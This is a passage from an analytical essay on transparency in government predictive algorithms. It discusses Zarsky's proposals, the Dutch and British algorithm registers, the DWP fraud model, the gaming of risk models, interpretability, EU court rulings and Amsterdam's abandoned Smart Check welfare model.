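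Danaher also questions whether enough people will care. They probably will when a model could lead to their being audited for tax, but most lack the expertise to judge the analysis. He adds that officials who answer to the public may give in to popular prejudice. This is a serious difficulty for Zarsky in particular, because if the majority is as self-interested as the column in *Communications of the ACM* supposes, it may press officials to shift the checks onto other people. Publishing error levels for each group would at least let those people see the shift.

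In the second part of the essay, also on the website of the technology-ethics institute IEET, Danaher argues that telling people an agency is analysing their data does not protect their privacy unless they can also tell it to stop. This is correct about control, and people can rarely make a tax authority or a border force stop. But being told can still help them correct a record or campaign against the practice.

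Danaher is also unimpressed by the idea of trusted experts. He notes that governments already rely on them, and that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, was a vetted contractor. The example shows that vetted people can break a promise of secrecy. It also points to a gap in Zarsky's proposal. Experts may tell the public about a hidden agenda, but Zarsky does not say who decides whether there is one if an expert thinks a model is unfair and the agency disagrees.

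### Asking for the records

American open-records laws let the public request documents from government bodies. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman used these laws to test how much people could learn about predictive algorithms in state and local government. They filed 42 requests in 23 states about six widely used programs, to find out what policy judgements the algorithms embodied and how useful and fair the algorithms were. In almost every case, the answers fell short of what Brauneis and Goodman considered meaningful transparency.

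Overbroad claims of trade secrecy were part of the problem, but Brauneis and Goodman conclude that genuine trade secrets are not the biggest obstacle, because people can usually understand what matters about a model without seeing its code. They think governments should record what they wanted an algorithm to do, how they put it into use and how they validated it, and that contractors should tell the agency enough about how they developed it. Their proposal supports Zarsky's view that transparency can require an agency to produce new information. It also suggests that he gives the source code too much weight at stage B, where a record of the objectives and tests might be more useful to outsiders and easier to release.

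### The Dutch and British registers

Some governments now publish details of their algorithms without being asked. The Netherlands set up a public register after a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud after algorithms had helped to select them. The register's coverage was poor at first, and in October 2024 DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the national audit office had found only 5 per cent of the government's AI systems in it.

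The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 participating organisations. Only 41 descriptions concerned high-risk AI systems, 653 concerned "impactful" algorithms, and the rest, just over half, concerned other algorithms. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, but Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined. Six of the 25 safety regions, which coordinate emergency services, had published at least one description.

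An empty page is hard to interpret because a town with no entries may have no algorithms or may not have reported them. Ministries have been trying to fill in missing entries. The economic affairs ministry told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that it aimed to publish all its high-risk systems by the end of 2025 and would now concentrate on impactful algorithms, including those that select people or cases by risk. The health ministry's plan, also sent to the lower house, left many impactful algorithms until 2026. Existing entries can also be incomplete. One entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in March 2025, covers an impactful algorithm already in use, but the field for its impact assessment is blank.

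Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, began in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in 2024. It had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the preceding year, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 it had 125. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met a target to record every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025 before the end of that year. The target did not cover the many public bodies attached to those departments.

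The form covers much of what Zarsky wanted from stages A and B. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) announced new fields for the model's performance and for how the team cleaned the data and checked whether they were complete and representative. But the rules for filling in the form require less disclosure than Zarsky advised. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department may describe its data only in broad terms, or withhold the details, if full disclosure would help people evade the tool. A program that matches records to clean up a database is normally outside the requirement. Zarsky also thought record matching need not be public, but he wanted an expert audit in place of publication, which the policy does not provide.

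### What a fraud model's record reveals

*Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry that the Department for Work and Pensions added to the British register in December 2025, describes the kind of system Zarsky writes about. The model predicts which requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, are likely to be fraudulent, and an official then reviews them. The entry discloses that the model uses claim data and was trained on the outcomes of past requests. It also identifies the official responsible, but only by job title, which partly meets Zarsky's condition that shaming needs an identifiable person.

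Most of the detail is missing. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 redacted fields, including the datasets used in development, how staff cleaned them and even the model's name. The department says the information could help fraudsters. That is plausible for some fields, but it is hard to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing whether the training data were complete.

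DWP describes the model's performance only as "around 3 times more effective" at finding fraud risk than a random sample. Readers can't tell from this how many of the model's flags are wrong. If 1 per cent of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 3 per cent of the flags would be right; if 20 per cent were fraudulent, about 60 per cent would be right. In the traveller example, the first setting is nearly 80 times better than random selection, yet more than 99 per cent of its flags are wrong.

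The department's most senior official gave more informative figures to a parliamentary committee. Trendall reports the official's statement that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The department pays about 1.4 million advances a year, so the model's correct flags amount to less than 0.2 per cent of them, which is roughly its support. Calculating its confidence would also require the number of people it flagged, but the scale of its use is withheld from the register entry.

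For the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysts compared groups by the share of flags that an official confirmed, which is the same as confidence. They found that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though those flags were less likely to be right. A single figure for the whole population would not have shown this kind of fault. The department promised to retrain the model.

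Few claimants are likely to read any of this. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, members of the public wanted the information to be available but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them, and BritainThinks called it "a very low engagement topic". Zarsky anticipated this, writing that interest could spread from a few experts to everyone else. The benefits model is a fair example, since campaigners pressed for its records for years before the press and members of parliament took up the details. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records increase public trust, but gives no findings.

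Those experts have no formal way to challenge a redaction in the register. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the register borrows its exemptions from freedom-of-information law but not the complaints procedure, so departments risk "marking their own homework". Zarsky's closed group of experts could read the 17 redacted fields under a duty of secrecy and report publicly on whether each needed to stay hidden.

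## Deciding what to disclose about the model and its results

Once an agency has published its datasets and error levels, people will want to know which factors in the model lead officials to stop one traveller and not another. In *Transparency in data mining*, Zarsky finds a strong case for disclosing these factors, because the public should be able to scrutinize officials and the people affected have a claim to an explanation. He still advises against publishing them because people who know the factors could evade the model, and he writes that a call to publish them "has no chance – and probably with good reason".

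Zarsky's final advice, which gives the factors to neither affected persons nor the public, fits poorly with his earlier argument that whatever affected persons learn should go to everyone. He says the case for secrecy needs to be weighed separately in each setting, but he leaves that work for later.

### What evaders could learn

In the longer article, *Transparent Predictions*, Zarsky argues that disclosure can undermine a policy, weaken the government's authority and create harmful stereotypes. Danaher discusses the objections about undermining policy and creating stereotypes in another essay for IEET.

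How much a disclosure helps evaders depends on what it contains. A list of vast datasets is of little use to an individual, and few people could use source code. The indicators that raise a person's score are far more useful to evaders. Some are minor offences that tend to accompany serious ones. Publishing these may deter people from committing them, but it also warns terrorists to avoid them. Other indicators are innocent acts. If charitable donations correlated with tax evasion, publishing this would help evaders and might also discourage honest people from giving.

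Disclosing traits that people cannot change doesn't help them evade detection, but it may create stereotypes. If people hear that law professors evade tax more often than others, some will conclude that law professors are dishonest in general. Data mining could also cast suspicion on people nobody had thought of as a group, such as those whose names end in "y", who have no organisation to defend them. Zarsky suggests teaching the public more about statistics, but Danaher suspects that governments would find secrecy easier.

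The objection that disclosure would weaken a government's authority by revealing its mistakes is less persuasive, because a government that makes real mistakes ought to lose some authority.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, quote a more worrying argument from Zarsky's article, where Zarsky draws on the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. If people learn that the tax authority audits only those who meet certain criteria, everyone else can cheat safely, so publishing the model might increase evasion. An agency can reduce this danger by also checking some people at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check.

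### Gaming and the alternatives to secrecy

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as changing one's behaviour to alter a model's estimate without changing the characteristic the model is supposed to measure. For example, if a health insurer rewards exercise, a customer who straps the fitness tracker to a dog is gaming the model, but one who takes up running is not.

One of their examples is a set of American guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways, which told officers to look for a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can clean its cars, while innocent drivers go on using air fresheners, so gaming harms innocent people as well as the agency. Suppose that 1,000 cars show these signs and 10 of them carry drugs. If eight couriers hide the signs, officers who rely on the list will search 992 cars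 to find two couriers.

Besides keeping its model secret, an agency can add factors, change the model often, collect data from more sources or rely on things that people cannot easily alter. For example, police can patrol bridges, which drug couriers can hardly avoid, or use dogs, because drivers cannot hide the smell of large quantities of some drugs. Bambauer and Zarsky say that American police cannot realistically keep their models secret, because they must document and explain their grounds for every arrest and for most stops and searches. Explaining single cases reveals less than publishing the whole model, but a drug ring that collects enough explanations can work out much of the rest of the model.

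Secrecy can also fail without any leak. In a 2002 paper that Bambauer and Zarsky cite, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss described how a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights to learn which ones the American passenger-screening system flagged, then use only the unflagged members for an attack.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming happens but argue that governments and companies invoke it far too broadly. Gaming works only if the indicator is loosely tied to what the agency wants to know and people can feasibly change it. Few people can hack into an agency's data, so gaming usually requires them to change their own behaviour. The change must also lead to a wrong decision. A prisoner who learns that steady work improves the chance of parole, and whose new job makes reoffending less likely, deserves the better score. Complex models are also harder to game because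 people can't easily tell what changing one factor will do. Cofone and Strandburg add that agencies have their own interests in choosing secrecy over a model that is harder to game.

Their view has some experimental support. *Can transparency hurt?* compared taxpayers who knew only the average chance of an audit with others who knew exactly how that chance varied. The results gave no evidence that disclosing the details reduces compliance, and in one version of the experiment compliance was higher with full disclosure. Real audit formulas are probably much more complicated, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen if the IRS published its own.

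An agency could apply Cofone and Strandburg's conditions to each factor separately. A tax authority loses little by revealing that it compares declared wages with employers' reports, because taxpayers pass that check by declaring their wages. It would lose more by revealing the size of deduction that triggers an audit, since evaders could stay just below it. Zarsky's advice suits the deduction threshold but is too broad for the wage comparison. The case for secrecy is stronger when an agency is looking for terrorists, because they are patient and need to succeed only once.

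### Requiring a model that people can understand

Instead of publication, Zarsky would require every model to be interpretable, even if this made the process less efficient. Officials would hesitate to use ridiculous factors, because these might leak and embarrass them. The people affected would not learn the reasons but would at least know that somebody was looking into the matter. It is odd, though, to rely on leaks of information that the agency is trying to keep secret. Giving a judge or an independent inspector access to the model would make better use of interpretability.

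Interpretable models seem to lose less accuracy than Zarsky assumed, at least on the kind of records that governments mostly hold. He cites a 2011 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost on classifying documents, a task in which a model may weigh tens of thousands of factors. Tax returns and benefit claims are tables with far fewer. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable models with seven commonly used ones on 20 datasets in table form and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An interpretable model may still be less accurate in some cases, and the finding does not extend to images or free text. An agency that wants to use an opaque model should therefore build an interpretable one too and compare their accuracy.

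A small decision tree is a standard interpretable model, although a footnote in Zarsky's chapter names decision trees as a technique that tends to produce results nobody can explain. A small tree is a short series of questions, such as whether a traveller paid in cash and whether the ticket was one-way, and anyone can follow the answers to the result. Trees become hard to follow when they grow very large or when software combines hundreds of them. The requirement should therefore apply to the finished model, whichever technique produced it.

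### Requiring a theory of causation

Zarsky also considers a stricter rule, under which an agency would need a theory of why a factor accompanies an offence before acting on it, but he decides against it. Developing theories would slow the work down and might sometimes be impossible. A causal story would also deepen the stigma, because it gives people a reason to think badly of everyone who fits the pattern. And people can imagine a cause for almost anything, so the rule would do little to restrain officials. For instance, anyone can explain why a terrorist might pay cash for a one-way ticket, but Zarsky points out that the explanation isn't necessarily true.

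Selbst and Barocas (2018) help explain why interpretability is not enough here. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, they distinguish models that nobody can follow from models that people can follow but whose rules make no intuitive sense. An official may see exactly how much a factor adds to a score and still not know whether it should. People then rely on intuition, which can catch obvious mistakes but is a poor guide to the true patterns nobody would have imagined, which are what make data mining worth doing. Selbst and Barocas would have developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected, so that others can judge whether they took enough care.

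An agency can also test a strange pattern on new cases by comparing the people the pattern flags with people chosen at random. This seems a better safeguard than having a theory of why the pattern holds, since the test may reject a plausible pattern or confirm an odd one. Understanding causes still helps an agency decide what to publish. Drugs cause the smell that dogs detect, so telling couriers about the dogs helps them evade detection less than telling them about the air fresheners.

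### Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice

European law now requires more than Zarsky asked for. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU law under which airlines give passenger records to the authorities, who compare them with databases and criteria set in advance. The court held that the words "pre-determined criteria" rule out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result. EU authorities therefore cannot screen passengers with the constantly learning models that Zarsky described.

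The court also took a middle position on disclosure. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work so that they can decide whether to seek redress, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless there is a threat to state security. This gives the people affected much more information than Zarsky's assurance that somebody is looking into the matter, without making the model public.

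In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. That information helps an honest customer, but someone who wanted to game the model would ask for it too. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

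The effect on governments may be limited, since the GDPR lets legislatures restrict this right for purposes such as public security and taxation.

### Stage D: measuring what the model misses

Zarsky has no such reservations about stage D. He says the government should study how well the model works, how many cases it misses and how it affects minorities, and should publish the findings. In 2013 he knew of no concrete rule that required this, although the DHS template for civil-liberties assessments included questions about effects on minorities and less harmful alternatives. He cites a study that found extreme bias in the New York police's stops of people. The study was an expert report in a lawsuit against the city, which suggests that agencies may not do such research unless forced to.

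False positives are easier to count than false negatives, because officials check the people whom the model flags. False negatives show up only in random checks of unflagged people, and these checks hardly work when the offence is rare. At the first setting in the traveller example, 20 smugglers remain among about 990,000 unflagged travellers. If officials check 10,000 of these travellers at random, they will find 0.2 smugglers on average, and about four times in five they will find none.

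If they found none, officials could conclude only that fewer than about 300 smugglers got through, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Since the model caught 80, they could not say whether it catches 80 per cent of smugglers or nearer 20 per cent. To find even 10 of the missed smugglers, they would on average have to check about 495,000 people, half of all travellers.

The method works well for common offences. If 5 per cent of unflagged benefit claims contain a serious error, 1,000 random checks will find about 50, which puts the true rate between roughly 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. The IRS's random audits are useful for the same reason. An agency that deals with rare offences should publish the range its checks support, however wide. It could also send testers through with hidden goods, but they will resemble only the smugglers the agency already has in mind.

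### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what Zarsky recommends and still ended up with a model it could not defend. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. If the model wrongly flags an applicant, investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

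The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so an analyst can see how each one affects the score. It used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city disclosed the factors and gave journalists several versions of the model. Zarsky had thought a call for this kind of openness had no chance of succeeding.

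The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's personal data commission reviewed and approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some factors, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop. It argued that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

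Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
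| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, a model cannot generally satisfy all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the second, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The British benefits department chose the equivalent of the last for its own fraud model, and by that measure Smart Check was biased against Dutch applicants. Governments should therefore publish the underlying counts for each group, so readers can calculate whichever measure they think fair.

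The city then reweighted past cases in the training data by nationality and outcome. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities. In its Algorithm Register entry, written before the pilot results, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than staff did.

The pilot's results contradicted both claims. Between June and August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than staff had and was barely better than they were at finding problems. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult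 to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports partly explains these results by noting that more than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, while staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would probably have fixed the excess of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 13 trials. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped settle this, though it would also have harmed more applicants.

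Although the model was readable, these problems appeared only when the city compared its results across groups, so interpretability cannot replace the studies that Zarsky wanted at stage D. Journalists also designed tests, which the city ran on records that it could not lawfully share. The totals showed that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, which the city had missed because it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

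The Pulitzer Center account says that staff also screened each application during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them, which ruled out a direct comparison between the model and caseworkers. The city had compared them earlier and found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. It went back to those caseworkers when it dropped the model. By June 2025 it had postponed a promised report on their biases several times.
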